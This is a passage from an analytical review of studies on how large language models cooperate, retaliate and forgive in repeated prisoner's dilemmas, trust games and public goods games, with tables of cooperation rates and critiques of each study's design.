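| δ = 0 | 9.2 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 3.1 | 100.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| δ = 0.5 | 27.4 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 100.0 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 65.2 |
| δ = 0.75 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 13.5 | 98.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 65.9 |
| 1 round | 10.3 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
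| 2 rounds | 10.1 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| 4 rounds | 21.4 | 24.0 | 46.9 | 21.1 | 30.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 40.6 |

The human column pools results from both payoff tables. With the first table alone, the human rates were 13, 18 and 36 percent, and most of the increase came between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, as the theory predicts. The models' pooled rate rose by five points between δ = 0 and δ = 0.5, even though steady cooperation is still not an equilibrium at 0.5, and it rose no further at 0.75. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 account for most of that rise, and both cooperated less at 0.75 than at 0.5. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to whether further rounds are possible but not to how likely they are.

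The models may be responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to the prospect of further rounds. A match with δ = 0, described in the prompt using a die, is the same game as a match described as one round, since both end after a single choice. Yet the six models cooperated twice as often with the die description, and the two Claude models account for nearly all of the difference. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of 32 choices when told there was one round and in all 32 when given the die description, while Claude 3.7 went from 8 of 32 to 20. The other four models averaged about 9 percent under both descriptions, as did people. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future triggers a cooperative habit even when no further rounds are possible.

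In the sessions with a die, Claude 3.5's choices hardly changed with δ, which is consistent with a default. But it cooperated in only 25 to 38 percent of its choices when the game had a fixed length, so its default depends on how the researcher describes the game.

The design also makes a response to δ hard to see. The rates cover all rounds, and the cooperative models often met o1 or DeepSeek-R1, which almost always defected. A model that opened with cooperation at δ = 0.75 and then retaliated would have a low rate, even if the longer future had influenced its first move. First-round choices would separate the effect of δ from the effect of retaliation. The problem is smaller for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which cooperated so rarely that they can't often have opened with cooperation, even at δ = 0.75, where an equilibrium with higher earnings was available. But defecting was still sensible for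 a player that expected its partner to defect.

### Cooperation in pursuit of one's own points

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, reports the largest effect of repetition. Every model was instructed to maximise its own total points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every combination of models played every game three times. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus 2 dollars for the player who named it and minus 2 dollars for the other. Each player gains by going one dollar below the other, so if both reason this way, they go from 5 down to 2.

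To combine the four games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the average rescaled payoff equals the share of cooperative moves. In the trust game, it equals the share of first players who invest, because the money the second player returns doesn't change the two players' total.

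Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the average score was 0.07. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half of the time in most games, and the others took advantage of it, so its score was below zero. When the games were repeated, with δ at 0.8 and each player seeing the last three rounds, the average rose to 0.59. All six models scored higher, from 0.50 for GPT-4o to 0.65 for Gemini without reasoning.

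Defection in the one-shot games is weak evidence of what these models would do without the instruction to maximise points. Their shift towards cooperation in the repeated games is more informative, because the incentives changed while the goal stayed the same. A model that defects or cooperates by default would have behaved the same way in both kinds of game. Most of these models shifted, as one would expect if their cooperation is strategic.

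The models' written reasoning agrees with their behaviour, though such text may not reveal what produced a choice. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 search the reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, and self-interest was the most common reason given for cooperating. When games were repeated, the models also often mentioned trust or their influence on the other player.

In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of a repeated game, although this lowers a model's later earnings if its partner retaliates. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common, starting from equal shares. After 1,000 steps, the average had risen from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition but had fallen to 0.02 without a mechanism. Repetition therefore favored the more cooperative models in this group,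 though a population with other strategies might have developed differently.

### Moving δ across the threshold

Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it hardly mattered under repetition. This looks like evidence against strategic cooperation, but they tried only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is

(3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5.

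All three values are well above it, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in every condition. A player who understood the theory and trusted its partner would have cooperated in all of them.

The result is still somewhat informative, because a higher δ makes cooperation safer for a player who is unsure of its partner. Suppose the partner either follows Grim, which cooperates until someone defects, or always defects. At δ = 0.7, following Grim earns more than always defecting if the chance of a Grim partner is above 43 percent. At δ = 0.9, a chance above 11 percent is enough. Models that were unsure of their partners therefore had some reason to cooperate more at the higher δ, but on average they did not. A run at δ = 0.3 would have been much more informative.

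According to Tewolde and colleagues, *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) found the same insensitivity to δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Because the two studies agree, the result is less likely to be due to chance. It is stronger evidence against the theory if the values of δ compared lie on both sides of the threshold.

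One experiment that did cross the threshold is in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), which entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and Grim. The prompt included the chance that the match would end after each round and the goal of maximising the total score. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which again puts the threshold at 0.5. A 10 or 25 percent chance of ending gives a δ of 0.9 or 0.75, above the threshold. For the newer pair of models, Payne and Alloui-Cros added a tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending, which gives a δ of 0.25, below the threshold.

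| Chance of ending | δ | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | – | – | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory predicts. It cooperated a little less when δ fell from 0.9 to 0.75 and almost stopped when δ fell below the threshold. GPT-4o mini cooperated at nearly the same rate when δ was 0.9 and 0.75, and slightly more often when it was 0.25, where a self-interested player should defect.

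Each tournament ran only once. It had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase gained copies in the next, so the mix of players changed. In the tournament with δ = 0.25, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. The two models therefore faced different opponents for much of the time.

A player's opening move can't be a response to its opponent's behavior, because it hasn't seen any yet. Matches at δ = 0.25 last 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. Since Gemini cooperated in only 2 percent of all moves, it can have opened with cooperation in at most about 3 percent of its matches. Its defection was therefore not just a reply to hostile opponents. The large share of opening moves may also explain GPT-4o mini's rise from 87 to 96 percent. A model that usually opens with cooperation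 and sometimes retaliates later will look more cooperative in short matches, because it has fewer chances to retaliate. GPT-4o mini still usually opened with cooperation when δ fell, but it may not have done so more often than before.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that the models' written reasons guided their moves. In one of their examples, Gemini mentioned the future but gave it too little weight. The match had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round. Gemini wrote that it should put short-term points first, and it defected against a generous version of tit-for-tat. Returning to cooperation would have earned more on average, because that partner forgives readily and the match was likely to continue.

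### What the players can see of the past

A high chance of further rounds gives a player reason to cooperate only if its partner can react to what it does now. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the players' ability to react separately from δ, by changing how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80. The prompt always gave a high chance of another round, such as 99 percent, and asked the players to aim for long-term earnings. Two or three copies of the same model played one of the four *CoopEval* games for up to 500 rounds. The study used seven open models, which wrote out their reasoning before each choice.

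The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in two of the games.

| Model | Dilemma, no past rounds | Dilemma, 1 | Dilemma, 80 | Trust, no past rounds | Trust, 2 | Trust, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 51.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 20.6 | 2.9 | 28.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 54.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 45.0 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 14.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 |
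| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 50.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

When players could see one previous round of the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation rose from 43 percent to almost 100. This fits direct reciprocity, since a player can't reward or punish moves it can't see. If the averages include the opening round, Gemma also cooperated before there were any past moves to see. In that case, the announcement that moves would be visible, or some other difference in the prompt, must have been enough to raise cooperation.

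Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In theory, more history should do no harm, because players who remember more can use every strategy available to players who remember less. The decline depends heavily on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models kept cooperating at or near 100 percent as the visible history grew from one round to 80. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 93 to 7 percent. Tewolde and colleagues varied the visible history between two and four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it made little difference, as one would expect from Liu and colleagues' results for that game.

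To test whether the models were struggling with the length of the prompt or reacting to the history in it, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered in all five models they tested this way, so length alone can't explain the collapse. A defection and the retaliation that followed it stay visible for 80 rounds, which gives the players repeated reasons to defect again.

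Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning. As the history grew, the models wrote less about long-term benefit but about as much about risk and betrayal. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were absent from the training samples. They take this as evidence that thinking about the future protects cooperation. But 98 percent of the samples ended in a cooperative choice, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. A test at a low δ could distinguish between these explanations, because a model that had learned to think ahead should defect there.

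In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect of visible history also depended on whether the models reasoned in writing before answering. When they answered immediately, five of the seven earned about as much with no visible history as they would from full mutual cooperation, even though no retaliation was possible. Written reasoning made them stop cooperating in that condition. In the trust game, visible history affected even immediate answers. The first player rarely invested when no history was visible, but a single visible round brought four of the seven models close to full cooperation.

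### Partners who stay and partners who change

Another way to remove the prospect of retaliation is to change the partner every round while the session continues. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, by Raina Gao and Tristan Raffo, tested this on five small open models and compared them with human data published by Eladio Montero-Porras and colleagues in 2022. Human cooperation roughly halved when partners changed. Phi and Llama cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, Qwen and Gemma hardly responded, and Falcon's cooperation rate stayed above 87 percent in both conditions.

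None of the five models matched the size of the human drop, and two showed a rise instead. At face value, this is strong evidence of cooperation that doesn't depend on retaliation, but the set-up allows other explanations. Each model played only one series of 100 rounds per condition, and the choices within a series influence one another, so a rise like Phi's could partly be chance. The models were also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

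When partners changed, the model played against an agent without memory, whereas the human subjects had played with people who remembered earlier rounds and could draw on them. The model also lost its own record of earlier moves, so the experiment changed both the partner and the available information. The prompt asked the model to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

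The most serious problem is that cooperation was always labelled "B", for blue, and the prompt always listed it before "Y", for yellow. The model had to answer with one of these letters. A model that preferred the first option, or the letter B, would produce a record like Qwen's whatever the payoffs were. A fixed preference like this could not by itself explain why Phi changed between conditions. Swapping the labels in half of the runs would show whether such a preference explains Qwen's record. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses abstract option labels in random order, which avoids part of this problem.

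### A horizon that the player never learns

All these tests depend on what the player knows about the length of the game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an error on this point in its first version. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted exactly 15 rounds and let them exchange promises. The first version compared the models with backward induction, which predicts defection in every round, and treated their steady cooperation as a departure from that prediction.

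Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the program and found that its prompt had given the number of the current round but never how many would follow. Backward induction requires both players to know which round is last, so a model without that knowledge cannot use it. In round 15, the model may reasonably expect a sixteenth, and if it thinks this likely enough, cooperating with a reciprocating partner can be its best choice. Averaged over blocks of rounds, the models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of valid choices, and they kept this up to the end. This could reflect strategic cooperation, intrinsic reciprocity or a cooperative default.

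Hiding the game's length is no better for testing the effect of δ, because the model's choice depends on its own estimate of the chance of another round, which nobody has measured. Two models could cooperate at different rates because one predicts ten more rounds and the other none.

The audit also found that a limit on reply length had cut off some models before they answered, and that the software had silently substituted a fixed move. Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed these moves from the corrected results. If left in, they would have looked like the models' default, because they stayed the same whatever the incentives.

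## Retaliation, forgiveness and the known last round

The move-by-move record of a repeated game shows how a player responds to a partner's defection and what it does in a round it knows is the last. Researchers have studied such records for language models since 2023. The largest study, in 2026, covered 25 models.

### Two rates and what they leave out

Two numbers describe how a player responds to its partner's last move. Let p be the share of rounds in which the player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q the share in which it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and a generous version that overlooks one defection in ten has p = 1 and q = 0.1. When p equals q, the partner's last move doesn't affect how often the player cooperates. This is true of a player that always cooperates (p = q = 1), one that always defects (p = q = 0) and one that tosses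 a coin (p = q = 0.5).

Grim, which defects forever after a single defection, has no fixed place on this scale because its p depends on the partner. Its p is 1 against a partner that never defects, but 0 against one that defects once at the start and then cooperates for the rest of the game. Grim never cooperates straight after a defection, so its q is 0, the same as tit-for-tat's. A low q therefore can't distinguish permanent retaliation from tit-for-tat, since the two differ only when a partner that has defected returns to cooperation.

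*SODE* (2026) uses a finer measure that accounts for the player's own last move as well as the partner's. The table shows what five strategies do after each of the four possible outcomes. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned R or T and changes it otherwise.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
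| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Grim | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

*SODE* measures retaliation by comparing cooperation after both players cooperated with cooperation after only the partner defected. This is more precise than q, which also counts rounds that follow mutual defection, when both players may be stuck defecting.

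### GPT-4 and a partner that defects once

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first tests of this kind. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave that number. The models played each other and three scripted partners: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. Against the partner that defected once, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

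In the 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* version, Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4's play as unforgiving and selfish. "Unforgiving" is accurate, but "selfish" doesn't fit all of their results. Each player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 and left the cooperator with 0. GPT-4 earned exactly 80 points, the total for ten rounds of mutual cooperation, against the constant cooperator, a copy of itself, and two other models that cooperated throughout. It therefore cooperated with these partners even in the tenth round, although it had been told the game would end there and defecting would have earned it 10 points.

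Grim plays the same way, and it also treats the last round like any other. GPT-4's p was 100 percent with the partners that always cooperated and 0 with the partner that defected once, so an average over all its partners would be a poor description of how it played.

GPT-4's behaviour also depended on how the prompt described the partner. When Akata and colleagues revealed in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, the highest-scoring strategy against such a partner. When they said instead that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round three. The researchers took this idea from experiments with people, who forgive more readily when they know that a defection may be an accident. GPT-4 scored lower by forgiving, because the scripted partner would have kept cooperating anyway and defecting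 would have earned 10 points a round instead of 8.

Other changes to the prompt had less effect. Akata and colleagues varied the order of the options, their labels and the unit of payment. In all but two of these versions, the two players cooperated in at most 10 percent of rounds. Both exceptions gave the payoffs in coins.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a similar shift towards exploitation in a model that had to work out its partner's strategy. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers estimated how likely it was to believe that the partner always cooperates and how likely it was to defect. In the one game they show, at round 14, the estimated chance of defection rises sharply once the model has settled on that belief. One game can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a low p can have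 two different causes, because a model may defect after cooperation either as lasting punishment or because it expects no punishment itself.

### Partners that defect at random

A year after the first GPT-4 results, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found models that forgave much more. It tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds, with 100 games in each condition. The opponents cooperated at random, each with a fixed probability from 0 to 1. The prompt included the last ten rounds and an instruction to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

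A player cannot influence such an opponent, so always defecting earns the most, whatever the probability that the opponent cooperates. A model that cooperates here is acting strategically only if it wrongly believes that the opponent responds to its moves.

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated in up to 40 percent of rounds. Its cooperation rose steeply when the opponent cooperated in 60 to 70 percent of rounds, and it mostly overlooked defections when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 percent. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually. It still cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and it didn't reach full cooperation even with an opponent that never defected. Fontana and colleagues conclude that both models are more cooperative than people.

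Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds against every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds against one that never did. Fontana and colleagues call this exploitative, but their comparison with known strategies places Llama 3 closest to Grim, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects in every remaining round. Against an opponent that defects in a tenth of rounds, the first defection comes on average in round ten, so Grim would cooperate in only about 10 of the 100 rounds, even though it defects only in retaliation. Their measure of unprovoked defection doesn't distinguish this retaliation from exploitation, because it counts every defection that follows a cooperative move by the opponent, even if the opponent defected earlier.

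These profiles also depend heavily on the set-up, as Llama 2's results show. In the ten-round games of Akata and colleagues, Llama 2 cooperated in every round with every partner, so it scored zero against the one that always defected. In the games of Fontana and colleagues, it learned to defect against a constant defector after 5 to 10 rounds. Much of the difference may come from the length of the game, although the prompts differed too.

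The amount of visible history also affected cooperation, but not in the same way for all models. When Fontana and colleagues showed Llama 2 the whole record instead of the last ten rounds, it began to cooperate again with the opponent that always defected, and it cooperated fully after round 50. They suggest that the model is biased toward positive words and makes poor use of long prompts. Liu and colleagues, however, found that long histories reduced cooperation in many games.

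### Twenty-five models and ten announced rounds

In April 2026, Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University released *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by far the largest study of the two rates. It covers 25 models and 38 games. Affonso counts ten of the games as cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games last ten rounds. The prompt states the total number of rounds, the current round and the full history, so a model has the information it needs for backward induction.

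Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials of each combination. The other nine, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only scripted opponents, with one trial of each combination. The 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma included tit-for-tat, Grim, constant cooperation, constant defection and a coin toss.

The table gives the two rates for ten of the models and, where Affonso reports it, their cooperation in the last two rounds. All figures are percentages except the number of games.

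| Model | Games | p: after cooperation | q: after defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 549 | 83.6 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
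| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 283 | 50.7 | 22.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 346 | 14.3 | 22.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most of the models respond strongly to what their partner did. Opus 4.6 nearly plays tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano defects almost constantly. A model that cooperated whatever its partner did would have high values of both p and q, and none of the 25 does. The highest q in the study is 24 percent, for a small Mistral model.

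Affonso calls the three Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to Grim because they almost never cooperate straight after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does either. For the frontier models, the distinction also rests on small numbers. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 has a lower q than Gemini 3 Pro and meets Affonso's stated criteria for a grudge-holder, yet Affonso lists it among the ordinary reciprocators.

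Much of what looks like a grudge in Gemini 3 Pro's lower p may be defection in round ten, the last round. The rates include that round, and Gemini 3 Pro always defected in it. Otherwise a lower p would seem better evidence of a grudge, because Grim goes on defecting after the partner has returned to cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro's partners cooperated in 67 percent of the first nine rounds. If the same share did so in round nine, its p before the last round was about 87 percent, not far from the Claude models' p.

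Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift can produce this, although Affonso writes that the pattern matches no known heuristic in game theory. After defecting, a player using this strategy defects again if the partner cooperated and switches to cooperation if the partner defected too. Llama's cooperation rates are so low that it follows the strategy loosely at best, and the finer measure from *SODE* would show whether it follows the strategy at all.

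Comparing models is difficult because the rates pool different opponents. Partners cooperated in 72 percent of the rounds that Opus 4.6 responded to, but in only 31 percent for GPT-5 Nano. A pure tit-for-tat player would have the same two rates against any mix of opponents, but a player that resembles Grim would have a lower p (the rate of cooperation after a partner cooperates) when more of its partners defect occasionally, as GPT-4's results show. The number of games also varied, from 56 to 90 even among the frontier models.

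The rates also pool different games. In a four-player public goods game where each player contributes between 0 and 10 tokens, it is less obvious what counts as the partner's cooperation. In two unusual versions of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points when both cooperate, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator earns 7 points in one version, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, more than they would earn by always cooperating. In the other version it earns 6, so taking turns earns exactly as much as cooperating. A defection in these games may therefore be part of an attempt to take turns. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting responses to the partner's last move separately for each game.

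### Who cooperates in round ten

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of its games in round nine but in none of its 61 games in round ten. Its partners' behaviour can't explain the drop, because if the model had responded to them at its usual rates, it would have cooperated in about half of the round-ten games. It evidently used the information that no round would follow, as a strategic player would.

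Its cooperation rate had stayed between 54 and 66 percent from round three to round nine. Full backward induction would have led it to defect from the start. Affonso compares the pattern to Kreps and co-authors' description of a self-interested player who cooperates until near the end. People's cooperation also collapses in a known last round, though it often starts to fall earlier.

GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell similarly, from 47 to 1.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's also fell to zero, but from only 30 percent, so it had not been cooperating steadily before.

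Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and in 41 in round ten, so it showed no such drop. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 also stayed above 50 percent. Affonso reports in the abstract that the Anthropic frontier models as a group cooperated 57 percent of the time in the final round, but the average of the four is 51 percent because Sonnet 4.5 fell to 32 percent.

Affonso interprets the lasting cooperation as "terminal-value cooperation", meaning that the model values cooperation for its own sake and doesn't need a later reward. This interpretation rests on the cooperation rates in the last round and on the models' written reasoning. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, and Gemini 3 Pro used it 1.4 times. But a player that punishes defectors may mention fairness as often as one that cooperates with everybody, so the word count is weak evidence of which kind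 of player a model is.

### What continued tit-for-tat would produce

The last-round figure of 57 percent is evidence against purely strategic cooperation, because a purely strategic player would have defected in the last round of all 72 games. But a model could reach that figure without valuing cooperation for its own sake if it kept playing tit-for-tat in round ten as it had in earlier rounds.

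Let x be the share of partners that cooperated in round nine. A player with Opus 4.6's two rates then cooperates in round ten with probability

0.928x + 0.045(1 − x).

Setting this equal to the observed 0.569 gives

**x = (0.569 − 0.045) / (0.928 − 0.045) ≈ 0.59.**

If about 59 percent of partners cooperated in round nine, Opus 4.6 treated partners in round ten just as it had throughout the game.

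The share of partners who actually cooperated in round nine might have been higher. Over the first nine rounds, partners cooperated 72 percent of the time. If that was also the share in round nine, continued tit-for-tat predicts 68 percent cooperation in round ten, 11 points more than Opus 4.6 showed. The model would then have defected against some cooperative partners at the end, a weak version of what Gemini 3 Pro did. But Opus 4.6's cooperation was already down to 56 percent in round nine, and the same calculation for that round gives a share of 58 percent. So the partners may have become less cooperative late in the game.

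Another of Affonso's results favours continued tit-for-tat. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the frontier Claude models cooperated with the script that always cooperates in every round, including round ten. However, each model played this script only once, and the result is hard to reconcile with Sonnet 4.5's large drop elsewhere.

A player that cooperates in the last round with those who cooperated, and refuses those who didn't, fits the definition of intrinsic reciprocity rather than unconditional cooperation. A learned rule that copies the partner and ignores the round number could also produce the same moves. Models can refer to tit-for-tat by name. Payne and Alloui-Cros quote a passage in which a Gemini model argued for opening with cooperation because tit-for-tat is "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving". The same passage miscalculated the expected length of the match, which affects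 whether tit-for-tat is profitable. It gave four rounds for a match with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, when the correct figure is 1.33.

Affonso has made the round-by-round data public, so anyone can check how the models behaved in round ten. The analysis would calculate p and q for that round alone and compare them with the values for rounds two to nine, within the same game and against the same script. The possible explanations predict different results:

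- If Opus 4.6 simply continued tit-for-tat, both rates should stay where they were, near 93 and 4.5 percent.
- If part of its cooperation was strategic, p should fall in round ten.
- If it values cooperation for itself and had retaliated only to keep partners cooperating, q should rise, because retaliation in the last round can't influence anyone.

Even if the rates did not change, the model could be either returning kindness or following a copying rule. The four payoff tables could help distinguish the two, because the temptation to defect ranges from 4 to 7 points while mutual cooperation always earns 3. A rule that only copies the partner should give the same p at every temptation, whereas a player that weighs its own gain against the partner's should defect more often when the gain is large.

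Seventy-two games, though, provide little data for such an analysis. If the share of cooperative partners was 59 percent, Opus 4.6 faced a defection in round nine in only about 29 games. The last-round rate itself has a margin of error of about 11 points. Several more trials of each combination would help more than additional games and would cost little for most models.

### Totals and a human benchmark

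Affonso's trial counts are inconsistent. The study reports 51,906 trials overall, but 54,560 in the part with 16 models and roughly 3,300 in the part with nine. The counts in its table of models add up to 51,906, so 54,560 may be the number of trials planned rather than the number completed.

The note on the last-round analysis contains a more confusing discrepancy. It gives sample sizes of 7 to 20 games per model, but 56.9 percent cannot be a share of seven games. It matches 41 out of 72, and the counts in the table of cooperation rates add up to the 7,668 games the note gives as its total, so the larger samples are almost certainly correct. If there were only seven games per frontier model, none of the last-round comparisons would mean much.

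The comparison with people is also weak. Affonso compares the models' cooperation rates with a human average of 37 percent and concludes that some models cooperate more than any representative group of people has. But that average comes from one-shot dilemmas, while the models played repeated games, in which people can cooperate far more often. Affonso also puts human cooperation in the last round at 10 to 20 percent, citing Embrey and colleagues, whose averages were lower.

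Affonso had planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's assigned personality, but did not run these checks at scale. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) runs similar checks on a prisoner's dilemma of the same length, varying the persona, the instructions and the way the prompt presents past rounds, with 30 simulations per condition. Its scripted partners include tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection, so the same design could test whether Opus 4.6's two rates hold when the wording changes.

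### When defecting at the end doesn't pay

In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player always gains by defecting in the last round. Defection there therefore doesn't show whether a model has reasoned about its incentives or only learned that players defect at the end. A better test uses a game in which contributing in the last round can be in the player's own interest.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game of this kind, the collective-risk dilemma. Group members pay into a common pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses a target, they risk losing what they have kept. A contribution in round ten is wasted if the others will reach the target anyway, but it may be worth making if the group would otherwise miss it.

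Alibaba's Qwen3-235B skipped the last contribution 93 percent of the time, whether or not the group needed it. It almost never stopped earlier, even when the pool had already reached the target, so it seems to have responded to the round number rather than the state of the pool. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly skipped the last contribution only if the group had already reached the target, which saves money without putting the group at risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, both models might defect in round ten and look equally strategic. Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero could come from either kind of behaviour.

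The experiment also includes GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than any model in Affonso's study. But the experiment doesn't replace a new run of the prisoner's dilemma, because the last move has different consequences in the two games. The profiles of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro therefore describe models from early 2026, and their successors may play differently.

Cooperation can also fade gradually as the end approaches. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose how much to produce, and each one's profit falls as the other produces more. The profit formula implies that self-interested players end up at 5 units each, while joint profit is highest at 3.75 each. When the experimenters made the opponent jump to 5.625 in round six, the model retaliated by raising its own quantity to 5. When the opponent cut back to 2.5 in the next round,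 the model forgave it and returned to 3.75, although 6.25 would have earned the model the most at that moment.

The researchers say that the model's concern for the other player shrinks steadily as fewer rounds remain. They calculate that concern from the quantities the model chooses, by finding the weight on the opponent's profit that would make each choice optimal. Almost any choice yields some such weight, so the calculation describes the decline without explaining it. A model imitating how people behave near the end of a game would produce the same decline.

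A control condition without a known end would help to separate these possibilities. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) includes both games whose length the two players know and games of arbitrary length. If cooperation declines in round ten only when the players know it is the last, the stated ending caused the decline. If it declines in both conditions, the more likely causes are earlier defections or the growing record of past rounds in the prompt.

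## Public goods: group contributions and sanctions

Answering defection with defection hurts only the defector in a two-player game, but in a group it also hurts members who kept contributing. In the three-player public goods game from *CoopEval*, each unit contributed pays every player 0.5. If only A free rides, A earns 2 and B and C earn 1 each. If B retaliates by withholding too, A's payoff falls to 1.5, the same as under full cooperation. B also earns 1.5, but C, who still contributes, earns only 0.5.

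Retaliation can still deter free riders if the whole group stops contributing after the first lapse. With n players and a return of m per unit, a free rider gains 1 − m in the current round and loses n × m − 1 in every later one. The calculation used earlier for Grim then gives

**δ ≥ (1 − m) / ((n − 1) × m),**

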